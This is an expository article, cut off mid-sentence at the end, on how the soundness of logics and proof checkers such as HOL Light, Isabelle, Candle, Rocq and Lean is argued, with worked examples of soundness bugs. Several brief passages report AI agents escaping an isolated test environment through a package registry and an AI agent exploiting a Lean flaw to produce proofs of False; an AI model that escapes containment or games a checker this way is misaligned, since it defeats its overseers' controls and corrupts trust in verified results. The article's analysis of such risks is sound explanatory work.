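# Trusting formal verification tools: how the soundness of logics and proof checkers is argued

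## What a machine-checked result rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program, a computer chip or a communication protocol, has a stated property. Engineers describe the system and the property in a formal language, and a computer program then searches for a proof or checks one that somebody supplies. A proof covers every run that the description allows, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone chose to try, so engineers use formal verification on operating systems, processors and aircraft software, where a rare fault can do serious damage. Mathematicians use some of the same tools to check theorems.

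Hardly anyone who relies on a machine-checked result has read the proof. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) assumes that any interesting formal proof is too long for a reader to be confident of having understood it. People rely instead on the tool's report that the proof is correct, and they need separate reasons to trust that report.

### A traffic light and its proof

For example, suppose a junction of two roads has one light for each road, and each light is either red or green, with no amber. The controller starts with both lights red and works in steps. At each step it reads two sensors that detect waiting cars, then changes at most one light. It may turn a green light red, but it may turn a light green only if a car is waiting on that road and both lights are red. The town requires that the two lights never be green at the same time.

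The specification is the formal statement of what people want to prove about the system. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give a general form for rules of this kind. Let P be the controller, x a sequence of sensor readings and s a number of steps, and let Viol(P, x, s) mean that running P on x for s steps has produced a violation, here two green lights. The specification is then:

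Safe(P): for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

We can settle a single instance with a test, by running the controller for s steps and looking at the lights. But there are infinitely many sequences of readings, so no finite number of passed tests proves the statement for all of them.

The usual proof goes through an invariant, a property that every reachable state of the system shares. For the traffic light, "at most one light is green" will do, and the proof has three parts:

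- The invariant holds at the start, when both lights are red.
- No step destroys it. Turning a light red cannot add a green one, and the controller turns a light green only from the state with two reds, which leaves exactly one green.
- It rules out a violation, which needs two greens.

Induction on the number of steps shows that the invariant holds throughout every run, without anyone having traced a run from start to finish. For a system this small, a tool could also check the states one by one. There are four combinations of colours, and the controller can reach three of them. Such a list is also a proof because it is complete, but the method does not scale by itself. As Kang and Kim point out, a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states.

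A verification tool works only within a formalism, meaning the logic in which people write the statements and proofs, with its axioms, inference rules and rules for definitions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a component called the kernel makes the final check that each step follows from the rules. Other tools search for the answer themselves. Either way, the output amounts to "proved" or "not proved".

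### Soundness and consistency

A logic or tool is sound if everything it accepts as proved is true under the intended meaning. If a sound tool accepts Safe(P), then no run of the controller, as its designers described it, ever shows green in both directions.

Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A logic is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. Every sound logic is consistent, since the two cannot both be true. But a consistent logic can be unsound, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem yields an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove, and one can choose a true statement of the form "every number passes this check", where the check is a computation. If we add the axiom that some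 number fails the check, the enlarged logic is still consistent, because a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to a proof of the original statement, which the original logic cannot prove. But the new axiom is false, so the enlarged logic is unsound. It can prove by calculation that each particular number passes, even though its new axiom is that some number fails.

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to secure mathematics by proving its axioms consistent, and Hermann Weyl objected that this would show only that the axioms were consistent, not that they were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert came in response to single out statements that people can verify by finite calculation. He held that a consistency proof does secure the truth of these statements, even when their proofs use abstract mathematics that no calculation could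 confirm. He extended this to general statements about all numbers, as long as each instance can be checked by calculation.

Safety specifications have exactly that shape, and Kang and Kim spell out the argument for them. Let T be the logic.

1. Suppose T proves Safe(P), but Safe(P) is false.
2. Then there are particular readings x₀ and a particular number of steps s₀ that end in a violation.
3. Running the controller for s₀ steps is a finite computation, and even a very weak arithmetic can reproduce any finite computation as a proof. So T proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
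4. From this T also proves that Safe(P) is false. It has now proved a statement and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, therefore, every safety statement of this form that it proves is true. Someone who verifies the traffic light needs the axioms only to be consistent, and need not believe that they are all true of some realm of infinite sets. However, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

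The argument depends on step 2, where a false claim has a finite counterexample. Drivers also want a waiting car to get a green light eventually. Suppose a tool wrongly accepts that, for one fixed sequence of readings, the light eventually turns green. No finite run refutes this claim, because a light that has stayed red for a million steps might still change at the next one. A consistent but unsound logic could prove such a claim without contradicting itself, so the user needs soundness for claims that something will eventually happen.

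### How one contradiction proves everything

A sound logic becomes inconsistent if someone adds a function f on the whole numbers with the axiom f(x) = f(x) + 1 for every x. Subtracting f(x) from both sides gives 0 = 1, as a footnote in the Isabelle manual points out. The axiom resembles the recursive functions that programmers often write, but as a program this one would never finish.

Now take a second controller, U, whose programmer forgot the condition that both lights must be red before one turns green. With cars waiting on both roads, U turns one light green at the first step and the other at the second. Two steps of simulation show that it is unsafe. Here is a proof that it is safe:

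1. f(x) = f(x) + 1, by the axiom.
2. 0 = 1, by subtracting f(x).
3. Let g be the number of green lights in any state that U reaches. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by g gives 0 = g.
4. So no reachable state has two green lights, and Safe(U) holds.

Every step obeys the rules, so a tool that checks them correctly must accept the proof. The same argument gives 0 = 2, and so g = 2, which means that both lights are green in every state. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, a fact logicians call *ex falso quodlibet* ("from a falsehood, anything"). Proof assistants contain a statement named False that ought to have no proof, and users speak of a "proof of False" when a tool accepts one anyway. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a soundness bug, where the kernel itself allows such a proof, from the ordinary case, where a user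 has assumed something contradictory. The ordinary case is easier to catch because a tool can list the axioms on which a theorem depends, and that list would include f but would not reveal a fault inside the kernel.

Tools therefore restrict what counts as a definition. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, is typical. *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel*, part of the Verus guide, gives the example of a function called bogus, which has the same form as f and which Verus rejects. A function that calls itself must come with a quantity that shrinks at each call and cannot fall below zero, so that the calls end. Verus accepts the function triangle(n), which adds the numbers from 1 to n, because each call reduces n by 1.

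### From the street to the chip

Even a flawless proof of Safe(P) shows only that a formula holds. Concluding from it that cars will not collide at the town's junction requires several further assumptions, and the tool can still report success when any of them is false.

| Link | A failure that the tool does not detect |
|---|---|
| Real-world need | The town asks only that the lights are never both green. A car that entered late is still crossing when the other road gets its green. |
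| Specification | A slip in the formula limits the rule to times when a maintenance switch is on. The switch is never on, so every controller satisfies the formula. |
| Model | The description assumes that a lamp obeys at once. On the street a relay sticks and a green lamp stays lit. |
| Formalism | A library contains a disguised version of f(x) = f(x) + 1. |
| Tool | A bug in the checker lets through a step that no rule allows. |
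| Compiler | The compiler swaps two instructions, and the chip turns one light green before it turns the other red. |
| Hardware | A memory cell flips and a stored "red" becomes "green". |

No proof checker can fix a fault in the links near the top of the table. Pollack distinguished whether a formal proof is a derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can check, from whether the theorem means what people claim it means, which only people can judge. To judge the meaning, they need to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions left open, but not the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proof systems (cryptographic methods for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it), counts the theorem statement among the things a user has to trust, because a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the check and establishes nothing.

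Kang and Kim give a recent example of a model that did not match the deployed system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. The environment had only been tested, not proved safe, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof about the same model would have been valid and would not have prevented the escape.

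A machine-checked result can also depend on a compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks C code that another program generates to monitor a running system. CopilotVerifier relies on the compiler Clang to work out what the C code means, so a bug in Clang could undermine its results. Compiling the checked code with different settings or another version of Clang could also change the program's behaviour, and the developers leave it to users to prevent this. They reasonably judge the risk to be small, though they don't prove it, because Clang is well tested and the generated code is simple.

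### What remains to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked result to be believed. It differs from project to project, and readers can't tell much about its size from the word "verified". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually candid account of one. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code and on some processors to the binary. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory and that the hardware works to specification, so the guarantee no longer holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit.

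Further proof can remove a component from the trusted base, but another usually takes its place. On the processors where the seL4 developers verify the binary, users need not trust the compiler, but they now rely partly on two automatic solvers that the developers say provide less assurance than Isabelle. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about another operating system kernel, xv6, and lists what a reader must trust: a formal model of the RISC-V processor, which is supported by tests but not by proof; the kernel of Rocq; a Python script that copies the xv6 binary into Rocq; and the command that lists the axioms.

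*Granite* (2026) goes a level lower and proves a processor design correct, which removes the design from the trusted base. The trusted base still contains a description of the processor's intended behaviour (about 700 lines), models of the memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and the program that prints the circuit in the hardware language Verilog. When a proof about software connects to the same description, the description no longer has to be trusted either, because an error in it would break one of the two proofs.

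The same tool can also have different trusted bases for a mathematician and an engineer. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the trusted base for a theorem as the source code of whichever checker examines the finished proof. Anyone who runs a verified Lean program must also trust Lean's compiler, its runtime and the code generator behind them. Carneiro's (2023) list for compiled Lean programs also includes hand-written replacements for parts of a program, which must behave as the logic assumes.

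### Two questions about the tool

Most of these links belong to one project, but thousands of unrelated results share the formalism and the tool, so a fault in either can affect any of those results. Trusting them requires asking separately whether the formalism is sound and whether the tool implements it correctly. Timothy Chow urged the same separation in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. He distinguished doubt about whether some axioms are consistent from doubt about whether a program might wrongly announce a theorem of those axioms.

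The soundness of the logic and the correctness of the checker must be established separately, with different kinds of evidence. A correct checker for a logic that contains f(x) = f(x) + 1 will certify the unsafe controller U, and a buggy checker for a sound logic may do the same. Soundness is a mathematical question, which logicians have studied for decades for the main candidate logics. To gain confidence that a program implements its logic correctly, people can keep the critical code small or run a second checker.

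The seL4 developers consider an inconsistent logic or a faulty proof checker a minor worry compared with their assumptions about code and hardware. If the axioms of their logic were inconsistent, they note, the consequences for mathematics would be more serious than those for one operating system. They assume only that the tool checked *this particular proof* correctly, which is weaker than assuming it has no bugs. A bug doesn't affect a proof that never triggers it, and people who are honestly trying to prove something seldom trigger one.

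That reasoning is convincing when a trusted team wrote the proof, but less so when the source benefits from acceptance alone, such as an AI system that searches for anything the checker will pass. Lean's developers therefore decide how to validate a proof by asking who wrote it and whether that person might be trying to trick the reader. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 an OpenAI agent turned one flaw in Lean into two working proofs of False.

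### Missed proofs and false proofs

A verification tool can err by failing to prove something true or by accepting something false. The first kind of error is ordinary. For example, Verus fails to prove the true assertion that triangle(10), the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, equals 55, because by default it unfolds the function's definition only once. The proof succeeds when the user raises the limit to 11, so the user loses only some time.

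No tool can find every proof. Kang and Kim use Turing's work on the halting problem to show that, for a broad class of safety rules, no procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. A tool that never accepts an unsafe program must therefore fail to accept some safe ones. Developers can accept this limitation, and they can even use unreliable components as long as these are outside the trusted base. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a paper on counterexamples in algebra, uses unverified heuristic search programs. They may miss a counterexample or write a file that Lean rejects, but neither mistake can make Lean accept a false theorem if its kernel works and the problem is stated correctly.

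A missed proof can do harm, since a team that cannot finish a proof in time may ship the system relying on its tests. But the team knows that it has no proof. A false proof gives no warning, because the tool's output looks the same as for a real one. The system may still be safe, since a bad proof can have a true conclusion, but nobody can tell from the output. Meanwhile, people may rely on the proof to drop a review or a round of tests, which some safety standards allow once a tool has gone through a process called tool qualification. If the controller is U, the crew installs it with a certificate of safety, and nobody sees evidence that it is unsafe until cars are waiting on both roads.

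## HOL Light, Isabelle and Candle: trusting a small proof kernel

Most of the code in a proof assistant searches for proofs, simplifies formulas or displays results, and a fault in any of it could in principle cause the assistant to accept a false statement. One design removes nearly all of this code from the trusted base. Robin Milner and colleagues developed it more than forty years ago for Edinburgh LCF, a prover for a "Logic of Computable Functions", and most interactive provers still follow it (Abrahamsson, *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, 2022). HOL Light is a particularly small example, with a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml in 2006 (Harrison, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*).

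### Theorems as a protected type

The LCF design uses the type system of the prover's programming language to control which code can make a theorem:

1. The prover has a data type for theorems. A value of this type holds a set of assumptions Γ and a conclusion p, written Γ ⊢ p.
2. The type is abstract, which means that code outside the kernel can store a theorem, read it and pass it on, but cannot build or edit one.
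3. The kernel offers one function for each rule of the logic. The function takes theorems or formulas, checks that the rule applies to them and returns a new theorem.
4. All other code, including anything a user writes, has to call these functions whenever it needs a theorem.

Every theorem in memory therefore comes from a chain of rule applications. Harrison compares this with an operating system, where only the kernel may run in privileged mode. The argument has two premises: the kernel's functions apply the rules correctly, and the programming language stops other code from tampering with theorems.

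HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), where every term has a type and variables can stand for functions and properties as well as objects. Isabelle/HOL and another prover, HOL4, use close variants of this logic. In the table of HOL Light's ten rules, λx. t means the function that maps x to t.

| Rule | What it produces |
|---|---|
| REFL | t = t |
| TRANS | s = u, from s = t and t = u |
| MK_COMB | s(u) = t(v), from s = t and u = v |
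| ABS | (λx. s) = (λx. t), from s = t, if the assumptions leave x open |
| BETA | (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | p, under the assumption p |
| EQ_MP | q, from p ⇔ q and p |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | p ⇔ q, from a proof of p that may assume q and a proof of q that may assume p |
| INST | a theorem with terms in place of its variables |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem with types in place of its type variables |

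HOL Light defines the logical connectives and quantifiers, such as "and", "or" and "for all", in terms of equality. True abbreviates (λp. p) = (λp. p), and False abbreviates ∀p. p, the claim that every statement holds. HOL Light adds three axioms. Extensionality makes (λx. t x) equal to t, choice provides an operator that picks an element with a given property if there is one, and infinity makes the basic type of individuals, ind, infinite. Two further rules let users define new constants and new types.

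Three of the ten rules are enough to derive t = s from s = t, though no single rule does this. The derivation treats the equality sign as a function, so that s = t means (=) applied to s and then to t. It starts from a theorem Γ ⊢ s = t.

1. ⊢ (=) = (=), by REFL.
2. Γ ⊢ (=) s = (=) t, by MK_COMB from line 1 and the given theorem.
3. ⊢ s = s, by REFL.
4. Γ ⊢ (s = s) ⇔ (t = s), by MK_COMB from lines 2 and 3.
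5. Γ ⊢ t = s, by EQ_MP from lines 4 and 3.

A programmer can wrap these steps in an ordinary function and use it like an eleventh rule. If the programmer passes EQ_MP the wrong theorem, EQ_MP raises an error because the formulas don't match. A different mistake might return a validly derived but unintended theorem, such as s = s.

### Datatypes without help from the kernel

Numbers, lists and trees are also outside the kernel. The kernel's rule for new types only lets a user make a type that corresponds one to one to a nonempty set of values in an existing type. To get the natural numbers, the library starts from the axiom of infinity, which provides a function f from the type ind to itself that never takes two inputs to the same output and misses at least one value. The library picks a missed value as zero and uses f as "add one". The new type corresponds to the smallest set that contains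 zero and is closed under f. The library then uses the ten rules to prove induction as a theorem about this set.

For lists and trees, a program called a datatype package automates similar work. It encodes each tree in types that already exist, turns the set of valid encodings into a type, and proves the facts that users expect, such as that a leaf never equals a branch. Before the package can define a recursive function such as triangle(n), it has to prove that some function satisfies the equations. No function satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1, so the proof fails and the definition can't introduce a contradiction. A recursive definition doesn't always have to terminate, though. Harrison notes that HOL Light can justify every tail-recursive definition, meaning one where the function calls itself only as its last step. For example, a program for f(x) = f(x + 1) would run forever, but any constant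 function satisfies the equation.

A bug in the datatype package can therefore make a definition fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles datatypes itself, and a July 2026 bug in that part of the kernel let through a proof of False, as described in the release notes (Lean, 2026). The bug prompted Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, to write the post *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic.

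The drawback is mostly the extra work and time. Somebody has to program all these proofs, and the computer has to run them for each new type. Calculation is also slower, because the prover must derive the answer to a sum through the rules instead of having the processor add the numbers. Abrahamsson describes the usual choice as one between slow, safe calculation and fast calculation by insecure methods outside the trusted part. There is also a subtler drawback for people who care which axioms a result needs. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) audited a consistency proof in Isabelle/HOL and found that it depended on the axiom of choice, although the model they had built contained no choice operator. Choice had come in at four places, including the datatype package.

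### Writing the proof out

An LCF-style prover normally throws its proofs away. The kernel checks each step as it happens, and only the theorem stays in memory. This saves space, but anyone who wants to check the result has to run the same prover again and trust it, along with its compiler.

A tool meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if it writes out proofs that a much simpler program can check. A checked proof can then be trusted even if the tool that found it is large and unreliable. This design is compatible with the LCF approach because, as Harrison says, programmers can easily make an LCF kernel record its steps. Several provers for higher-order logic can export their proofs in a shared format called OpenTheory.

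Pollack made this kind of checking the centre of his account of why anyone should believe a formal proof. The file a user writes usually contains only instructions that lead one particular prover to find a proof, whereas a program without any search procedures can check a full derivation. Such a program can be short enough to read, and a person who understands it has an indirect reason to believe proofs that nobody could read. But Pollack also reports a remark by J Moore, one of the developers of the prover NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a careful reader would have done better to read the proofs. If the prover leaves steps out of the derivation, the file shrinks, but the checker has to reconstruct them and becomes harder to trust.

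Even when a checker makes no mistakes, people can misunderstand what it has proved. Part of the problem is technical, because the checker works on a data structure while people read text on a screen. Someone could define notation that displays the theorem 0 = 0 as Safe(U), the claim that the faulty traffic-light controller is safe. Pollack complains that discussions of LCF-style provers often overlook this and treat the kernel as the only critical code. He wants every prover to support an official syntax with a simple and exact relation to the data structure.

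To guard against errors in the compiler, operating system and processor, Pollack suggests running the checker on several platforms. He doesn't find it credible that independent platforms would produce the same error. But the method wouldn't reveal an error in the checker's own code or in the logic, since it would be present on every platform.

### The overloading flaw in Isabelle/HOL

Errors in the logic itself have come from the rules for definitions. Early versions of the original HOL prover, an ancestor of HOL Light, accepted definitions whose right-hand side mentioned a type variable that did not occur in the type of the constant being defined. For example, a truth value c could be defined as "the type α has exactly one element". Then c is true if α is replaced with a one-element type and false if α is replaced with bool, the type of truth values.

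Isabelle/HOL had a problem of the same family that was much harder to see. Its users can give one constant different definitions at different types, so that + means one thing for numbers and another for matrices. Programmers call this overloading, and large parts of Isabelle's libraries depend on it, because it allows a single proof to cover every structure with a suitable +. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, give an example that worked in versions before Isabelle2016:

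1. Declare a constant c that can have a value at every type, and leave it undefined for now.
2. Define a type τ whose elements are True and c_bool, where c_bool is the value of c at type bool. The rule for new types requires a nonempty set, and this one contains True.
3. Define c_bool as the statement "τ does not have exactly one element".

If c_bool is true, then True is the only element of τ, and step 3 makes c_bool false. If c_bool is false, then τ has the two elements True and False, and step 3 makes c_bool true. Both cases are contradictory, so False can be proved in a few lines. The definitions are circular because τ and c_bool depend on each other. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check did not follow dependencies through types.

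Experts had examined this mechanism repeatedly. In 1997 Makarius Wenzel argued that overloading was safe, but his analysis left out type definitions. Years later Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 hardly checked overloaded definitions. Isabelle2007 had a stricter check, but it also ignored types. Kunčar and Popescu found this gap in 2014, along with an unrelated error in the check that led to a contradiction even without type definitions.

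Their repair, which Isabelle2016 adopted, puts two conditions on a set of definitions. No two definitions may overlap, so a constant cannot get two meanings at one type. No chain of dependencies may be infinite. A constant or type depends on every constant and type in its definition, and a constant also depends on the types that make up its own type. Built-in items such as bool and equality don't count, because users cannot redefine them. The rule applies to every instance formed by replacing type variables with types. The example fails because τ depends on c_bool, which depends on τ, so the chain never ends.

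Kunčar and Popescu prove that any set of definitions that meets both conditions is consistent. The usual argument for higher-order logic interprets each type as a set and each constant as an element of such a set, then shows that the rules lead only to true statements. This argument fails with overloading, because the meaning of an overloaded constant depends on its type, and two different types might correspond to the same set. Kunčar and Popescu therefore interpret only types without type variables, and read a general statement as the collection of all its instances. Since every chain of dependencies ends, they can assign meanings in order, starting with items that depend on nothing else. False is not true in the resulting model, so it cannot be proved. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) later gave a machine-checked consistency proof in HOL4.

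Kunčar and Popescu call consistency "a crucial, but rather weak property". In further work they showed that one can remove all definitions from a proof to get a proof in plain higher-order logic. This guarantee is stronger because it means definitions add no new theorems about what existed before them.

The proof assistant Rocq keeps overloading out of its trusted part by reducing it to existing features. Isabelle's developers could not simply have done the same, because the reduction needs types that can depend on values, which higher-order logic lacks. A simple logic keeps the kernel small, but a feature that users want may then need a new rule and a new argument that the rule is safe.

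People disagree about how much such flaws matter in practice. In a thread with Schmalz on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The example above supports him to some extent, since hardly anyone would write those three definitions by accident.

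### Gödel's limit and Harrison's proof

People discovered the flaws so far by finding contradictions. A proof that the prover is sound would be better evidence, and in 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to give one for a detailed model of its own kernel.

He could not prove the most obvious statement, that HOL is consistent, in HOL. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent logic with enough arithmetic. If somebody did derive the consistency of HOL within HOL, the derivation would show that HOL is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two nearby statements:

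- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs use a model that interprets types as sets. Without the axiom of infinity, ind can be a set with one element and bool a set with two. If A has a elements and B has b, there are bᵃ functions from A to B, so every type built from ind and bool is finite. All these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, and ordinary HOL has infinite sets.

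With the axiom of infinity, ind must be at least as large as the natural numbers ℕ. The types then include one as large as the set of all subsets of ℕ, another as large as the set of all subsets of that, and so on. The model needs a single set with room for all of them, and HOL cannot prove that there is one. Axiom I provides it by asserting that there is a size ι, larger than ℕ, such that whenever a set is smaller than ι, so is the set of its subsets. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that such a size exists, so most mathematicians already accept stronger assumptions than Harrison's.

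Harrison was mainly worried about the code. His proof would not reassure someone who doubts HOL itself, because it relies on HOL with an extra axiom, which such a person has even more reason to doubt. Nearly all the implementation bugs in provers of this family had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. His own example can be turned into a proof of False. HOL treats variables with the same name but different types as different variables, so x of type bool and x of type α are distinct. The function λx_bool. x_α ignores its input, so the prover can show that it gives the same result for True and for False. If α is then replaced by bool and the code does not rename one of the variables, the function becomes λx_bool. x_bool, which returns its input, and the theorem becomes True = False. HOL Light has a rather intricate function to prevent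 this, and Harrison proved that his model of it works.

One objection to using HOL Light to prove that HOL Light has no bugs is that a bug could have produced the proof. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would have to affect this particular proof, and that Isabelle/HOL, whose internals are quite different, can recheck the recorded steps. Both replies are sensible for a proof written in good faith.

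His omissions are more serious. His model had no rules for definitions, which is where Isabelle's flaw lay. It also simplified the OCaml code, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two features of OCaml that defeat the protected theorem type. At the time, a program could change the characters of a string in place, and so edit a theorem after the kernel had approved it. Another feature, "object magic", lets a program bypass the type system. In both cases, the second premise of the LCF argument is false even if all ten rules are correct and the kernel implements them faithfully.

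Benzmüller and Kirchner have since shown more precisely where Gödel's limit applies, for a version of the logic without type variables. They compare two ways of requiring infinitely many individuals. The first is an endless list of sentences stating that there are at least two individuals, at least three, and so on. Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove that adding the whole list is consistent, because a proof of False could use only finitely many of the sentences, and a large enough finite model satisfies those. The second is a single axiom like HOL Light's, which no finite model satisfies, so this method fails. They argue from Gödel's theorem, in a step they did not formalise, that no other method within Isabelle/HOL could prove that the logic with this axiom and choice is consistent. They could prove it after adding a universe of sets. The stronger assumption is therefore needed only for logics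 with an axiom of infinity, but ordinary verification uses the natural numbers and so needs that axiom.

### Candle

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to cover the rules for definitions. They also proved that a kernel written in CakeML follows the logic's rules. CakeML is a programming language similar to OCaml, with an exact mathematical definition of what each program does and a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. Their theorem replaces axiom I with an explicit assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists.

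Candle applies the same treatment to an entire prover. It is a copy of HOL Light in CakeML and reads nearly the same input. Abrahamsson, who built it with Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell, points out that processors run machine code, and that the systems which turn OCaml into machine code are far more complex than any kernel. They also have to handle programs that users type in while the prover is running. The proof covers all of this in three stages:

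1. **Source code.** At every moment of a run, each theorem in memory has a derivation. Ordinary code only moves theorems around, which cannot make this false, and the earlier kernel proof covers each call to a kernel function.
2. **User input.** Candle repeatedly reads a command, runs it and prints the result. It rejects any command that tries to construct a theorem directly or to use the kernel's private output channel. The team did not have to prove that this loop does everything users want, only that it never reaches a state for which CakeML defines no behaviour.
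3. **Machine code.** The correctness theorem for the CakeML compiler carries the result over to the program that the processor runs.

The first stage turns the LCF argument into a machine-checked theorem. The proof could not rely on the type system alone, because CakeML's definition of how programs run largely ignores types. Some of the protection comes from the restrictions on user input. In a few places the team also added code that only forces a check that an argument has the right form, and the compiler later removes this code.

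A theorem about machine code has to concern something visible from outside, and here it concerns output. Candle will print any text a user asks for, including "⊢ False", and users can install their own routines for displaying formulas, so the guarantee covers only one channel. Whatever appears on that channel is a theorem, and although the format is hard to read, people can recover from it the exact statement and the definitions and axioms behind it. This directly answers Pollack's worry about printing, but to benefit, users must call the function Kernel.print_thm, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. By default its output goes to the same place as ordinary text, and separating the two requires editing a C file and rebuilding the system.

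Candle also reduces the trade-off between safe and fast calculation. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a kernel rule that directly evaluates recursive functions on numbers and simple data, and proved the rule sound. This makes the kernel larger, but size matters less than it would in HOL Light because a proof covers the new code.

A user who believes a theorem from Candle still relies on several things:

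- HOL4 checked Candle's correctness proof properly. HOL4 is a conventional LCF-style prover without a comparable proof of its own.
- A large enough universe of sets exists. The claim that each theorem follows from the rules does not need this, but the claim that each theorem is true does.
- The formal definitions of higher-order logic and of the output format mean what people think they mean.
- The processor behaves like the formal model of it in the proof.
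- The Linux system, the C compiler and the C code that passes on the output all work.
- The user has read the statement and the axioms printed with it.

Pollack foresaw the first item in 1997. Verifying everything beneath a proof checker produces another proof that is too long to read, so believing it requires a proof checker. Candle has the same problem, but it makes an undetected error less likely. If the other assumptions hold, Candle can output a false theorem only when it contains a fault and HOL4 has accepted an invalid proof that the fault is absent.

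## Rocq and Lean in 2026: false statements that proof checkers accepted

Rocq and Lean use richer logics than HOL Light, and their kernels do more. In 2026 people began using AI to help search both systems for faults, and by September they had found more than a dozen soundness bugs. Several of these led to complete proofs of False that the official checker accepted.

### What the two kernels check

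In Rocq and Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims. If the kernel assigns the type False to an object, the system has accepted a contradiction.

HOL Light derives datatypes and recursion from its ten rules, whereas Rocq and Lean have kernel code for much of this:

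- **Inductive types.** A user declares a type such as lists or trees by listing the ways to construct its elements. The kernel then generates a recursor, which is the rule for induction and recursion over that type.
- **Recursive functions.** Rocq's kernel contains a guard checker, which accepts a recursive function only if each call works on a smaller piece of the input. It should reject f(x) = f(x) + 1, where the call works on x itself.
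- **Equality by calculation.** The kernel treats two expressions as the same if calculation leads from one to the other, as with 2 + 2 and 4.
- **Universes.** Types have types of their own. The kernel arranges them in levels called universes, because a type of all types would allow a version of Russell's paradox.

Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the logic itself. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Werner translated ordinary set theory into this kind of type theory, and a dialect of the type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs some additional very large sets, so a contradiction in that dialect would be a contradiction in a slightly extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect. But these translations concern the logic's written rules, and the faults of 2026 were in programs.

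### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search for soundness bugs in proof checkers, with hints from experts. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Until then people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, according to an estimate by the developers of MetaRocq, a project to verify Rocq's type checker.

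A single experiment matched about seven years of earlier discoveries. This mostly reflects how little people had looked before, since few users of a proof assistant try to break it. Experts also gave the model hints, so the count doesn't show what it would have found alone.

Stérin's search found nothing in Lean, but this turned out to be weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sound. The security researcher Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a fault made public in July affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. The fault was therefore already in the kernel during Stérin's search.

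Rocq's developers keep a list of past faults, *critical-bugs.md*, and rate each by whether a user could trigger it by accident. Several of the titles suggest bookkeeping errors, such as "missing lift in checking guard". Rocq represents variables by numbers that depend on where an expression stands, so the code has to raise ("lift") those numbers when it moves an expression inside another one. The programmers had forgotten this step, so the program applied a correct rule of the logic to the wrong variable.

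MetaRocq's developers wrote a formal model of Rocq's core logic in Rocq itself. They also wrote a type checker for that logic and proved that it accepts an object only if the rules give the object that type. The proof has important gaps:

- It assumes that every calculation in the logic ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove it.
- It takes the guard checker as given and assumes that it behaves properly.
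- It leaves out the module system, which lets users package definitions and reuse them with different parameters.

The verified checker is also a separate program. Rocq users normally run a kernel written in OCaml, which has no such proof.

Public vulnerability databases describe five faults in Rocq, some of which may be among Stérin's seven, and all of them fall into these gaps. Three are in the guard checker. In one of these, recorded by Red Hat, a recursive function passes itself to a second recursive function, which then calls it on an input that isn't a smaller piece of the original. The guard checker follows such a call through an ordinary definition but not through another recursive function. An attacker can use the gap to define a type D that is equal by calculation to its own negation, "D implies False". A contradiction follows in a few steps:

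1. Suppose d is a proof of D. Since D is the same as "D implies False", d is also a function that turns any proof of D into a proof of False.
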